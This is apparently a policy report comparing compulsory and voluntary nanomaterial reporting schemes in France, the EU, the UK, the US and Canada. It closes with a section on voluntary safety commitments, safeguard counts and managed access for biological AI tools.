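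By 2025, 96% of French declarations carried a standard chemical identification number, far more than in the first year. Other fields remained weak. The form asks what type of article a substance goes into, and companies chose "other" for 86% of their answers, then typed explanations such as "cosmetics", "not known" and many spellings of "not applicable". Some of these answers are reasonable, since a face cream is not legally an article. ANSES warned that the copying function spreads errors, because one supplier's bad entry can reappear in the declarations of all its customers.

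In *Exploitation des données issues de la déclaration annuelle des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2025), ANSES judged that the information now required could describe the substances in detail, and that France could largely trace them. But the register still held only fragmentary information on how and at which sites companies used the materials, and on how workers or neighbours might be exposed.

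### Registers in Belgium, Denmark and Sweden

ANSES lists Belgium, Denmark, Sweden and Norway as the other European countries with registers. Belgium's is the most similar to France's and uses the same 100-gram threshold. The main difference is that a Belgian company must register a nanomaterial before putting it on the market, whereas a French company declares it the following year. Belgium started with substances in 2016 and added mixtures in 2018. It left out products that other laws already covered, such as medicines and foods.

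Denmark's register, unlike R-Nano, is limited to mixtures and articles that consumers can buy and that may release nanomaterials. It covers products sold from 2014 onwards. In principle, it should give the public a better picture than R-Nano does of the nanomaterials in products on sale in shops. But Denmark exempted cosmetics, food, and paints in which the nanomaterial serves only as a pigment, among other products, so the register omits many of the best-known consumer uses.

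Sweden added nanomaterials to its existing national products register instead of building a separate one. Companies already had to report chemical products to the register, and from 2018 they also had to state whether those products contained nanomaterials. This was cheap for the government and familiar to companies, but the requirement covers only products that fall under the older rules. Norway also collects the information through its existing register of chemical products.

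### The EU's observatory

A company selling in several of these countries faced different definitions and forms. The European Parliament had called for an EU inventory in 2009, and some member states wanted a single register. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had consultants study the options and held a public consultation in 2014. It decided against a register and asked the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which administers REACH, to run an online observatory instead. The EU Observatory for Nanomaterials opened in June 2017.

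The Commission decided against an EU register mostly because it would create work for companies, including many small ones, and the existing national schemes had not yet produced clear benefits for health or the environment. It also argued that much of the information already existed in different places, so the EU could improve transparency by collecting and explaining it, without a new law.

The argument about benefits had some force because the French data were poor at the time, but it was premature. France had collected only a few years of declarations, and Belgium and Denmark were just starting. Campaign groups objected that an observatory could only repackage what others had gathered, and they were largely right. The observatory's searchable list of nanomaterials on the EU market draws on REACH registrations, cosmetics notifications and the French and Belgian registers, so this alternative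 to compulsory reporting relies partly on data from two countries that require it.

### Nanoscale forms under REACH

REACH requires companies to register substances they make or import in amounts of one tonne or more a year, and to supply safety data with the registration. REACH has always covered nanomaterials, but companies did not initially have to describe them separately. A manufacturer could register titanium dioxide and say little about its nanoscale grades. A 2018 regulation has required separate descriptions since 1 January 2020.

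The regulation introduced two concepts, the nanoform and the set of similar nanoforms, which ECHA's *Webinar on revised REACH annexes for nanomaterials* (2019) explained to companies. A nanoform is a nanoscale form of a substance with a particular size range, shape and surface. Two grades of the same chemical with different coatings may therefore count as two nanoforms, and a registrant has to characterise each one. If several nanoforms are similar enough for one safety assessment to cover them all, the company can treat them as a set. According to a notice republished by Chemycal, a news service on chemicals regulation, the changes also affected the required hazard data and the safety assessment, and existing registrants had to update their files by the same date.

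By 1 January 2020, ECHA had received 95 submissions covering 36 substances, about 12% of the roughly 300 for which it expected updates, according to National Law Review's *ECHA Urges Companies to Provide More Data on Nanoforms* (2020). Half of the incoming files failed ECHA's completeness check. ECHA reminded companies that nanomaterials covered by REACH but without a valid registration were "illegally on the market", according to CosmeticOBS, a cosmetics trade site.

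The 12% is the figure for the day the rules took effect, and late files were bound to follow. Some of the 300 may also not have needed a REACH registration, because ECHA based that estimate partly on the French and Belgian registers, which include materials far below one tonne, and on the Commission's catalogue of nanomaterials in cosmetics. Even so, the response was about as poor as the NMSP's, although companies had known the date for a year and could, in theory, lose the right to sell if they missed it.

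ECHA can check individual registrations and order companies to correct them, whereas Defra had no power to make companies complete their forms under its voluntary scheme. In one decision, ECHA told a company that its description of a set of similar nanoforms was inadequate, and ordered it to update its file and, where relevant, its safety report by a deadline. The company could appeal within three months. ECHA also held a webinar in February 2020 on the most common faults in the first files, and its staff answered companies' questions in *Webinar on practical advice for registering nanoforms* (2020).

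Correcting files in this way is slow. In August 2025, more than five years after the rules took effect, the German environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium) wrote that many registrations still lacked comprehensive data on the identity and properties of nanoforms. *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025) also reports that companies and authorities had trouble deciding which nanoforms were similar enough to group. Too few international test methods suited nanomaterials, and legally requiring companies to submit test results does not fix that.

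### The UK after leaving the EU

The UK never built its own nanomaterial register. The EU's nanoform rules took effect on 1 January 2020, while EU law still applied in the UK, and Great Britain carried them over into its own version, UK REACH, at the start of 2021. Companies that make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year now register it with the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. Northern Ireland remains under EU REACH.

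British companies must therefore describe their nanoforms much as European ones do, but most of the data have yet to arrive. The UK lost access to ECHA's registration database, and the government let companies already trading under EU registrations send basic details first and full data later. The first deadline for full data was October 2023. Ministers moved it to October 2026, and in 2025 they proposed moving it to October 2029. Nearly two decades after the VRS opened, British regulators have no source comparable to R-Nano for finding out which nanomaterials are on the market in small quantities.

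### Weaknesses of compulsory registers

Most of the French tonnage consists of materials that industry used long before anyone talked about nanotechnology. In 2024 silica and carbon black, the soot-like powder that strengthens tyres and colours ink, made up about 95% of the mass produced in France and 86% of the mass imported, or roughly nine-tenths of the 340,000 tonnes. Carbon nanotubes are not among the 15 categories above 100 tonnes. The total tonnage is a poor measure of a new technology's growth, since it rises and falls with the output of a few bulk products.

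This doesn't mean a register should leave out the old pigments. They include titanium dioxide, which was used in the 1990 rat experiments. Exempting familiar materials, as Denmark did for pigments in paint, saves companies a lot of paperwork but gives the government less information about some of the largest exposures.

The choice of definition can greatly change the totals. In 2022 the Commission revised its recommended definition of a nanomaterial, and French ministries asked ANSES what would happen if R-Nano adopted it. ANSES's *Note d’appui scientifique et technique* (2026) sorts the 2022 declarations by how likely each is to drop out of the register. One new test excludes materials with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre. For solid spheres, this limit corresponds to a diameter of 1,000 nanometres, so few true nanomaterials should fail it. ANSES worried more about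 a requirement that the particles inside a cluster be "identifiable", because the definition does not explain who must identify them or how. Silica particles fuse into clusters in which the individual grains are hard to make out. If companies read the wording in their own favour, silica could drop out of the register even if French factories produced as much as before. Silica made up about 42% of the declared tonnage for 2024.

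Confidentiality limits the register's value to the public. French rules automatically withhold quantities, trade names, customers and all details of a substance's identity except its chemical name. The government publishes names, uses and aggregate tonnages. Consumers cannot use R-Nano to find out whether a particular paint contains nanoparticles, and toxicologists outside government cannot use it to learn the size or coating of the nanomaterials on sale. Companies rarely ask for further confidentiality. In 2025 they requested it for only 127 declarations, and 37 substances, including research materials, remained entirely hidden. Compulsory reporting worked in France partly because the law gave companies in advance most of the protection that Defra had struggled to promise.

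Registers also contain very little about hazard. The second of the two articles in the French code lets the government ask a declarant for the available information on a substance's dangers and on exposure to it, which Defra and EPA had also wanted. According to *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire*, the French authorities had made no such request by January 2026, after 13 rounds of declarations. ANSES has recommended that they use this power.

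The reporting burden falls largely on the companies that know least about the materials. French distributors at the end of a supply chain often receive their supplier's declaration number late, and in 2025 the government extended the deadline by a month mainly for their benefit. The average French declarant filed 8.3 declarations that year, and one filed 133. Declarants can complete each one fairly quickly by copying the supplier's data. ANSES wants to simplify the form, but it also wants companies to file separately for each site, report the number of workers concerned, and cover finished products and waste. It acknowledged that it had not yet consulted the companies that would have to supply this information.

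A low threshold adds paperwork but covers materials that REACH misses. In 2025, 72% of the French declarations of produced or imported materials were for less than a tonne. REACH would not have required registration for most of these, unless the company also handled larger amounts of the same substance in other forms.

### Whether a register changed a safety decision

It is hard to identify a ban, exposure limit or product withdrawal that R-Nano brought about. French public health bodies have requested extracts from it a little over 28 times since 2013, about twice a year. They used the data in epidemiology and in studies of workers' exposure, notably to titanium dioxide in construction. This is useful groundwork, but *Dispositif national EpiNano* (2025), a review by the national public health agency, Santé publique France, of its programme for monitoring nanomaterial workers, still described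 the number of people exposed as undetermined. The register records tonnes and companies, but nobody has to report how many employees handle the material.

The important European decisions about particular nanomaterials came from toxicology. ANSES cites two ECHA classifications, one of silver as a suspected reproductive hazard and one of long multi-walled carbon nanotubes as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. Experts reached both by assessing studies of harm and did not need the French register's data on distribution. The registers' clearest regulatory use so far was in ECHA's estimate of 300 substances, which showed how few companies had complied with the nanoform rules.

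EU cosmetics law is a better example of compulsory notification leading to action. A company that wants to sell a cosmetic containing certain nanomaterials must notify the Commission six months beforehand, with toxicity and exposure data. If the Commission has doubts, it asks a scientific committee for an opinion. In 2024, after the committee had raised concerns about several notified materials, the EU banned 12 nanomaterials from cosmetics, including forms of copper, gold and platinum. The notifications often lacked detail, as in the other schemes, but officials received each one before the product went on sale and had a procedure for judging it and the power to refuse.

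## Compulsory rules in the United States and Canada

Once a company had filed the notice that TSCA required for a new chemical, EPA could restrict or forbid its manufacture or ask for more data, a power much like the one the EU used on cosmetics. EPA began using this power on carbon nanotubes in 2008, while its voluntary programme was still open. Companies already making nanoscale forms of chemicals on the TSCA inventory, such as titanium dioxide and silver, did not have to report them until August 2018.

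### Carbon nanotubes as new chemicals

*Toxic Substances Control Act Inventory Status of Carbon Nanotubes*, a notice EPA published on 31 October 2008, distinguished carbon nanotubes from graphite. Because the inventory might already list a particular nanotube, EPA did not declare all of them new chemicals, and makers had to check whether theirs was listed.

EPA traced some of the confusion to its own advice. Some years before, it had told one manufacturer that the company's material was already on the inventory. EPA later concluded that the material was a nanotube and told the manufacturer to file a notice, but other companies may have taken the original answer to mean that all nanotubes counted as ordinary carbon.

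EPA planned to start checking nanotube makers after 1 March 2009. WilmerHale's *US EPA Announces March 2009 TSCA Enforcement Campaign* described the preceding four months as a grace period and predicted that EPA would probably be more lenient with companies that came forward during it. This was close to the amnesty that commenters had wanted for NMSP participants, but it was a law firm's expectation, not a promise from EPA. It also came too late to reassure anyone deciding whether to join before the Basic Program's deadline.

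In September 2008 EPA reached its first consent order for a nanomaterial, a binding agreement with the company Thomas Swan on a multi-walled nanotube. According to Goodwin's *EPA Takes First-Ever Regulatory Actions Aimed at Potential Nanomaterial Risks* (2008), a law firm's note to clients, the company had to run a 90-day inhalation test in rats, give EPA a one-gram sample and supply data on the material's characteristics. Its workers had to wear respirators and impermeable gloves and clothing. It could make the nanotube for only one type of use and sell it only to customers who accepted the same conditions. The inhalation test was a type of hazard study that very few participants in the voluntary programme had supplied.

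A consent order binds only the company that signs it. To reach other manufacturers, EPA can issue a significant new use rule, which names certain uses of a chemical and requires anyone planning one of them to notify EPA 90 days ahead. On 5 November 2008, EPA issued the first such rules for nanoparticles, covering silica and alumina particles with chemically modified surfaces. EPA was worried about lung damage, mostly because of tests on similar dusts, and recommended a 90-day inhalation study but did not require one. In 2010 it issued two more rules, each for a specific type of carbon nanotube. GAO called these positive steps for new substances but noted that existing chemicals still needed further action.

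EPA received more than 50 new-chemical notices for nanomaterials between January 2005 and January 2009, and the total had reached almost 300 by May 2025 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials*). EPA still has little data on the hazards of these materials, so it mostly limits exposure. Its orders and rules require protective equipment for workers, forbid releases to surface water or directly to the air, and limit each material to the uses described in its notice.

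### From the voluntary programme to the first compulsory reports

In January 2009, EPA said it would consider a reporting rule for existing chemicals under section 8(a) of TSCA, which lets the agency require companies to report information they already have. The voluntary programme closed that December, and the first compulsory reports from companies already making nanomaterials were due eight years and eight months later, on 14 August 2018.

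| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| EPA prepared a draft | December 2009 to November 2010 | 11 |
| White House and other agencies reviewed it | November 2010 to April 2015 | 53 |
| Public comment and revision | April 2015 to January 2017 | 21 |
| Wait for the rule to take effect | January to August 2017 | 7 |
| Time for companies to report | August 2017 to August 2018 | 12 |

About three-fifths of the delay came before the public saw a proposal. EPA sent a draft significant new use rule on nanomaterials to the Office of Management and Budget on 19 November 2010. The office passed on comments from across the government in May and June 2011. According to GAO, EPA replied to the first set within a week and to all of them by 21 July. In June 2014 the office and other agencies were still reviewing the draft and EPA's replies.

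EPA eventually merged the draft with the reporting rule and took no further action on new uses. The lack of a new use rule probably mattered more than the lost time. Such a rule could have put nanoscale forms of listed chemicals through much the same review as new chemicals and let EPA impose conditions before manufacture began. The reporting rule gave EPA information but no power to hold up production.

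GAO's record does not explain the long review. The Environmental Defense Fund (2017), a campaign group that had wanted a stricter rule, blamed opposition "at every step" from industry and other parts of the federal government. The dates support its claim about opposition within the government, since the draft was with the White House and other agencies for more than four years.

The later stages were closer to ordinary rulemaking. EPA published its proposal on 6 April 2015, held a public meeting in June and extended the comment period in July. It published the final rule on 12 January 2017, with an effective date of 12 May. It had planned to issue guidance within six months of the rule, which might have been after companies had to start complying. Trade associations asked for more time, and EPA delayed the effective date to 14 August so that it could finish the guidance, according to National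 Law Review.

### What companies had to report

Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) called the rule the first federal environmental regulation to require reports specifically on nanoscale materials. It applies to manufacturers, importers and processors (companies that prepare a substance for sale after someone else has made it). They must report the chemical's identity, production volume, uses, manufacturing methods, exposures and releases, along with any existing data on health and environmental effects.

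EPA's rule, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), covers a substance only if it is solid at room temperature and at least 1% of it by weight consists of particles between 1 and 100 nanometres. Its small size must also give it "unique and novel properties", and those properties must be a reason for making it in that form. A cluster wider than 100 nanometres does not count, even if it consists of smaller particles. This could exclude some silica, a risk that ANSES also saw in the EU's revised definition.

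Companies must report each "discrete form" of a substance separately. A different shape or coating makes a separate form. A change in size does so only if the company altered its process to change the size or certain properties, and both the average size and at least one of those properties shifted by more than seven standard deviations (a measure of the spread in the results). In EPA's example, a powder with a surface area of 50 square metres per gram and a standard deviation of 5 would have to reach 85 to meet the test for that property. With a standard deviation of 10, it would have to reach 120. A company whose measurements vary more can therefore change its product further before it has to report again.

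Companies that had handled a covered material in the three years before the rule took effect had a year to report it. Anyone planning to make a new form must report it 135 days before starting, or within 30 days of deciding to make it if they decide less than 135 days ahead. Each form needs only one report, so the reports cannot show whether production is rising or falling, as France's annual declarations can.

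The exemptions are broad. Companies with annual sales below $11 million do not have to report, nor does anyone making small quantities solely for research. EPA also exempted substances that companies had notified as new chemicals since 2005, which excluded most of the nanotubes it had pursued since 2008.

In 2017, EPA exempted companies from repeating information they had already given the voluntary programme. It had refused in 2008 to promise participants any exemption from future rules, and this small one came too late to encourage anyone to take part.

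### Objections to the proposal

Commenters argued that TSCA covers chemical substances, not particular sizes of them, which was close to EPA's position in 2008. EPA replied that section 8(a) lets it ask for whatever it "may reasonably require", including reports on different forms of one substance. A different particle size still did not make a chemical new, but EPA could ask about it. Companies also objected to questions about particle shape, impurities and environmental releases because the law did not list them. EPA answered that the law's list only gave examples, and that it had read the list that way since at least 1993.

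Other objections changed the rule. The proposal had excluded materials with only "trace amounts" of nanoscale particles, and companies asked for a specific percentage. EPA chose 1% because workplace safety rules already used that threshold for most chemicals. One commenter noted that the draft EPA first sent to the White House had set the threshold at 10%, so the final rule was stricter than that draft on this point. After companies complained that the original wording was vague, EPA added the requirement that special properties be a reason for making the material. It also raised the sales limit for small companies from $4 million to $11 million to account for inflation since 1983.

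Industry requests for more exemptions backfired. EPA had proposed to exempt zinc oxide and nanoclays, which it considered well understood. Makers of carbon black, silica, titanium dioxide, nanosilver and nanocellulose asked for the same treatment, while other commenters pointed out that EPA had not published the data behind the exemption. EPA decided that it had relied too heavily on limited information and removed the exemption for zinc oxide and nanoclays.

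Processors objected that they often did not know the particle size of the ingredients they bought. EPA told them to ask their suppliers but did not require suppliers to answer. If a processor still could not find out, it did not have to test the material or report it. The US rule had no equivalent of the declaration numbers that French suppliers pass to their customers.

### What the rule yielded

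EPA had expected 2,681 respondents. It estimated that each report would take 164 hours and that industry would spend 440,566 hours on the work over the first three years. EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*, a later request to renew approval for the paperwork, shows that 37 manufacturers and processors had reported since 2017. EPA received only 27 reports between September 2020 and August 2023, a period for which it had expected 285 respondents a year. By May 2025 the total was 90 notifications, and Bergeson and Hutton give just one for the final year.

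| US source of information | Period | Returns | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary programme | 2008–2009 | 31 submitters, 132 materials | Four companies agreed to discuss them |
| Notices for new chemicals | January 2005 to May 2025 | Almost 300 notices | Required in some cases |
| Section 8(a) reporting rule | August 2017 to May 2025 | 90 notifications, from 37 companies by 2023 | None required |

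The compulsory rule produced fewer reports in nearly eight years than the voluntary programme had in two. The comparison is unfair to the rule, because about half the materials in the voluntary programme came from one laboratory supplier, and because the rule exempted research samples and anything already reported. But EPA knew about these exemptions when it predicted 2,681 respondents. Even against EPA's older estimate of about 600 companies making or using nanomaterials, 37 is only about 6%, compared with about 5% for the voluntary programme.

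EPA may have greatly overestimated the number of companies the rule covered, or many companies may have failed to report. It is impossible to tell which from the returns alone, but the rule made it easy not to report. A company decides for itself whether a property is novel and whether that property is a reason for making the material. A company that has never measured its particles does not have to do so. When EPA renewed the paperwork, it lowered its forecast to 5.3 respondents a year by averaging past returns. The new forecast was more realistic, but an average of past returns is not evidence of whether companies were complying.

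EPA decided in advance not to publish an inventory of nanomaterials from the reports. It promised to put the non-confidential parts in ChemView, its public database of chemical information, but anyone who wanted a list of US nanomaterials would have to compile it themselves. EPA's only general description of the reports, relayed by Bergeson and Hutton, is that most concerned metals or metal oxides.

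It is also unclear whether the reports have influenced any decision. The renewal form includes a question about how agencies have actually used the information they collected. EPA answered by describing how its scientists would use the reports, such as to assess risks and decide whether to act, and named no material on which it had acted.

### Testing

In January 2009 EPA said it would also consider requiring tests under section 4 of TSCA, because so few companies had joined the In-Depth Program. It appears never to have issued a testing rule for nanomaterials. In 2010 GAO recommended that EPA complete its plan to use its "data gathering and testing authorities". GAO marked this recommendation as implemented after EPA published the 2017 reporting rule, which does not require tests.

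EPA obtained some testing by other routes. It could require testing in consent orders for new chemicals, as it did in Thomas Swan's. It also sponsored studies through the OECD programme of how fullerenes, two types of carbon nanotube, silver and cerium oxide behave in the environment and what harm they do there. This moved part of the cost to taxpayers, although EPA had noted in its interim report that TSCA makes manufacturers responsible for developing such data.

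EPA had more power under pesticide law, since nobody may sell a pesticide that EPA has not registered. In February 2012 it ordered every company with a registered silver-based pesticide to measure the size of the silver particles in its products, according to GAO. Under the reporting rule, by contrast, EPA could ask a maker of silver powder only for measurements the company already had or could reasonably obtain.

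### California and Canada

California required reporting earlier, from a much smaller group. A 2006 state law allowed its Department of Toxic Substances Control to demand information from chemical manufacturers. In January 2009, the month of EPA's interim report, the department wrote to makers of carbon nanotubes and gave them a year to answer. It asked how they detected nanotubes in the environment, how they protected workers and what they knew about safety. In May 2010, GAO reported that the state was collecting information on a limited number of nanomaterials and had made some of it public. At that point, EPA had not yet sent its draft to the White House.

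The department could move quickly partly because it was asking a few named organisations about one type of material. It knew which of them had not answered, and it did not have to define "nanomaterial" for a whole economy, an issue that took up much of the argument over the federal rule.

Canada planned to skip the voluntary stage. According to EPA, it was already developing a mandatory survey under its main environmental protection law in January 2009. But the government did not issue the survey until July 2015. It listed 206 nanoscale substances and required companies that had made or imported more than 100 kilograms of any of them during 2014 to report. The threshold was a thousand times the French one, so the survey would have missed many specialist materials. Because the survey listed specific substances, officials could see which ones drew no reports, which they could not do under EPA's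 open-ended definition. Bergeson & Campbell reported that Canada later began work on a framework for assessing the risks of nanomaterials, including those already in commerce.

### Did the voluntary programme delay regulation?

EPA presented the reporting rule as a consequence of the voluntary programme. EPA (2015) said the rule would fill some of the gaps identified in the interim report, and repeated the estimate that companies had reported only about 10% of commercial nanomaterials. Trade associations' submissions to the programme on silica and carbon black had described the industry as a whole but not individual materials, so the rule required each company to add whatever safety data it held on its own product. EPA also used the programme's concept paper to explain which polymers did not count.

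This is good evidence that the programme shaped the rule, but weaker evidence that EPA needed the programme to make it. EPA's advisers had discussed using its information-gathering powers in 2005, before the programme existed. EPA's reading of section 8(a) dated from 1993 or earlier, and a reporting rule did not require proof that nanomaterials were dangerous. The strongest argument for the rule was that EPA did not know what was on the market, which was equally true in 2005. The programme did quantify this gap in EPA's knowledge, which may have helped EPA justify the rule to the White House.

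The timing supports the view that the programme caused some delay. EPA first announced its interest in a voluntary scheme in May 2005 and did not commit even to considering a reporting rule until January 2009. Opponents of the rule also argued that new reports would duplicate what companies had already volunteered under the programme. EPA rejected the argument, but still had to answer it and write an exemption.

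Most of the delay, though, came after the voluntary programme closed. Thirteen years and three months passed between EPA's first notice and the August 2018 deadline, and the programme was closed for the last eight years and eight months. Planning and running it therefore account for at most about a third of the total. The programme also did not stop EPA from regulating nanotubes as new chemicals while it was open. Canada had no voluntary programme, yet it took more than six years to issue a survey it was already preparing in 2009. France went from law to first declarations in under three years, so a slow start was not inevitable, but the Canadian case shows that a voluntary scheme was not the only cause of a slow start.

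The argument that voluntary schemes delayed compulsory rules is stronger for the UK, where ministers responded to the failure of one voluntary scheme by proposing another. In the US, EPA could have avoided much of the delay its programme caused by drafting a rule while the programme ran, as Denison says its advisers urged. If a draft had been ready by the Basic Program's deadline in July 2008, it would have reached the White House more than two years earlier than EPA's did.

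## Voluntary commitments and safeguards for biological AI tools

In March 2024, more than 100 scientists who design proteins with AI signed ten voluntary safety commitments. Nobody checks whether they keep them. Since then, researchers have counted how many biological AI tools have any safeguards, and policy groups have proposed ways to control who can use the riskiest tools. Most AI law in the US and EU targets much larger, general-purpose models.

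### What the tools do and who makes them

AlphaFold 3, a biological AI tool from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. RFdiffusion3, from the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, designs new proteins, and Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, works with whole genomes. Researchers use such tools to find drugs, develop vaccines and make better enzymes. The large language models behind chatbots learn mostly from text and can explain biology to a beginner, but people without training may understand little of a biological tool's output.

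The fullest public count of these tools is in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Epoch AI found 1,196 models released since September 2024. Nearly half design proteins or small molecules such as drugs. Universities built the vast majority, though companies were far more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI classed as notable. The count relies on published papers, so it misses most of what drug companies build for their own use.

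Most of these models are small. Training the smallest takes about a day on a single AI chip, which a university laboratory can easily afford. About one in five adapts an existing model, and 58 of them build on ESM-2, a family of protein models. The developers of a popular base model can therefore affect dozens of later tools through their training data and release terms.

Biosecurity experts worry that someone could use a few biological AI tools to make a dangerous pathogen. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) points out that a tool that helps vaccine researchers understand an emerging virus could also help someone design a more harmful variant, though many biological tools contribute little to this risk. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes this danger from that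 of chatbots, which may mainly help people with little skill. Some biological tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible.

The tools still have considerable limits. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, Teran (2026) reports that biological foundation models still struggle with cases unlike their training data and with predicting the effects of viral mutations. The experts she interviewed described steady refinement over the winter of 2025–26 but no fundamental shift. Causing harm with a design also requires making it, which takes materials and laboratory skill.

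### The 2024 commitments

The commitments grew out of a summit on AI safety that the Institute for Protein Design held in October 2023. The organisers modelled the summit on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up guidelines for the safe use of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They announced the commitments at a conference in Boston on 8 March 2024. The table shortens the ten promises in *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), and its right-hand column gives the evidence that an outsider could look for.

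| Signatories promise to | Evidence available to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Do research that benefits society and avoid research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse | Little, since this depends on judgement |
| Support preparation for disease outbreaks and other emergencies, and the response to them | Published projects |
| Buy synthetic DNA only from companies that follow industry-standard screening | Purchase records, which laboratories do not usually publish |
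| Support better DNA screening | Published work with DNA companies |
| Continuously evaluate their protein design software and reduce all meaningful risks | Evaluations, if the developer publishes them |
| Support better ways of evaluating the software | Published methods |
| Review capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings | Whether meetings take place |
| Report concerning research practices | Very little, since such reports are usually confidential |
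| Communicate the benefits and risks of their research | Papers and software documentation |
| Revise the commitments as needed and share them with newcomers | Changes to the text |

The promise to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders is the most precise, because a laboratory either does this or does not. The promise to evaluate software matters more for biological AI tools, but each signatory decides which risks are "meaningful". The signatories also agreed to openness by default, limiting access only to systems with identified risks they could not resolve. They wrote that safety risks should "never be overstated or used as an unjustified excuse to limit open science".

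People sign as individuals, and according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, a signature does not imply that the signer's institution endorses the statement. The organisers told GeekWire (2024), a technology news site, that they had no intention of enforcing the commitments, and their spokesman, Ian Haydon, called implementation "the next and most important step". Signatories may carry out each promise as they see fit and need not report on their progress. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes "obligations to report concerning research practices", but these cover matters such as a colleague's intent to cause harm.

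Sign-ups came quickly and then slowed. The list had more than 100 names from more than 20 countries at the launch. A week later it had 154 names from 28 countries, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), a letter to a network of laboratories that develop protein software. By 24 April 2025 it had 186, an increase of 32 in 13 months. No Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signatories, but two were on the 2025 list, along with scientists from Microsoft, Merck and Moderna.

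Only active developers of AI for predicting or designing biological molecules can sign the commitments, though others can join a separate list of supporters. Nobody has counted the eligible developers, so the share who have signed cannot be calculated. The commitments deal specifically with protein design software. A developer whose tool predicts how easily a virus spreads could reasonably conclude that the evaluation promise does not apply, even though such a tool may be more concerning than most protein design software.

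No published study appears to have examined whether signatories have kept their promises. The main follow-up was the Responsible Biodesign Workshop in Washington in January 2025, which partly fulfilled the promise of regular meetings. Rosetta Commons (2025), in an account of its first biosecurity fellowship, reports that about 40 people attended in person to work on putting the commitments into practice. The resulting recommendations, in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, focus on DNA screening, assessing the risks and benefits of design tools, and continued contact between scientists and policymakers, but none of these would show which signatories had complied.

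*Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025), compiled by two volunteers, contains between 10 and 20 examples of developers' public statements on biosecurity. Its entry for AlphaFold 3 records that the developers acknowledged the risk of misuse, consulted experts and tested the model for dangerous uses. Developers can use the collection to see how others have handled the subject. It cannot show how many have said nothing, because the volunteers searched for organisations that had made statements.

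### How many tools have safeguards

The widely repeated figure that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards very probably comes from an earlier Epoch AI dataset. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) described more than 360 models, of which fewer than 3%, or about ten, had safeguards such as filtered training data, risk evaluations or access controls. Villalobos and Atanasov chose the models by hand, giving priority to recent ones with high capability, large scale or scientific importance. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards, so a random sample of biological tools would probably have given a lower figure.

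Epoch AI used a different method for its newer count. Its researchers searched three academic databases, which returned about 34,000 results, and used language models to discard irrelevant papers and extract details, including any safeguards, from the rest. They then checked every biological AI model recorded as having safeguards. This removed safeguards recorded in error, but it could not recover those that the software had missed or that developers had described only on a website.

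Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 3.2% of 1,196 biological AI models. The share was 95% among the large language models behind chatbots and 1.4% among the other models. These percentages imply that about 38 models had safeguards, roughly 21 of them large language models and 17 specialised biological tools. Epoch AI's count included many more obscure tools than an earlier one, so the fall from nearly 3% to 1.4% does not show that developers became less careful.

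The 1.4% also overstates the gap, because many of the tools have no obvious dangerous use. On the other hand, Epoch AI counted any safeguard, however weak, and did not test whether it worked. The developers of Evo 2 and of the downloadable version of the protein model ESM3 left some pathogen data out of the training set. Epoch AI warns that someone with the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, may be able to undo these exclusions.

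The same data provide a rough test of the promise to evaluate software. Only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment before release, and 60% of those were large language models. That leaves about a dozen biological tools out of more than 1,100 models, all released at least six months after the commitments. Epoch AI did not record which developers had signed them, and a signatory could have assessed a tool without mentioning it in the paper. Still, the signatories also promised to communicate risks, and the count would be higher if many developers were publishing assessments.

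Another common figure, that 61.5% of the highest-risk tools are fully open, comes from the Global Risk Index, which the research organisations RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in September 2025. According to Zakaria (2026), *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the researchers found 1,131 tools, of which 890 came from the literature, 196 from experts and 45 from targeted searches. They shortlisted 367 with potentially frontier capabilities, then picked 57 to represent a variety of tasks, designs and possible misuses. They scored each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on how mature and available it was.

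RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", the category of highest concern, and 15 "Amber". The 61.5% would correspond to eight of the 13 Red tools, and one tool more or less would change it by nearly eight percentage points, so the decimal is misleading. The researchers deliberately selected the most advanced tools, so the 23% rated Red is not the share of all biological tools that are dangerous. The 13 are about 1% of the 1,131, although the researchers did not score the rest and could have found a few more.

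In Epoch AI's wider sample, the code needed to run the model was public for 58% of models, the training data for 46% and the weights for 23%. Fewer than 4% were available only through a hosted service. Public release lets other scientists check and improve the work, but developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### Managed access

Managed access means giving users different levels of access to a tool according to the tool's risk and the user's identity or purpose. Carter and Butchello wrote a managed access framework for NTI in January 2026, after holding a workshop and interviewing developers, funders and other experts. They divide tools into four risk levels. Developers would openly release only tools at the lowest level, and users of the other tools would have to meet criteria for legitimacy.

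The form of access a user gets matters as much as the user's identity. Anyone with a model's code and weights can run it, alter it and pass it on without oversight. Publishing the code and training data can have nearly the same result, because a skilled user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model. If the developer hosts the tool on its own servers and accepts requests over the internet, the weights stay private and the developer can see how people use it. Carter and Butchello would therefore allow less demanding identity checks for a hosted version than for a download.

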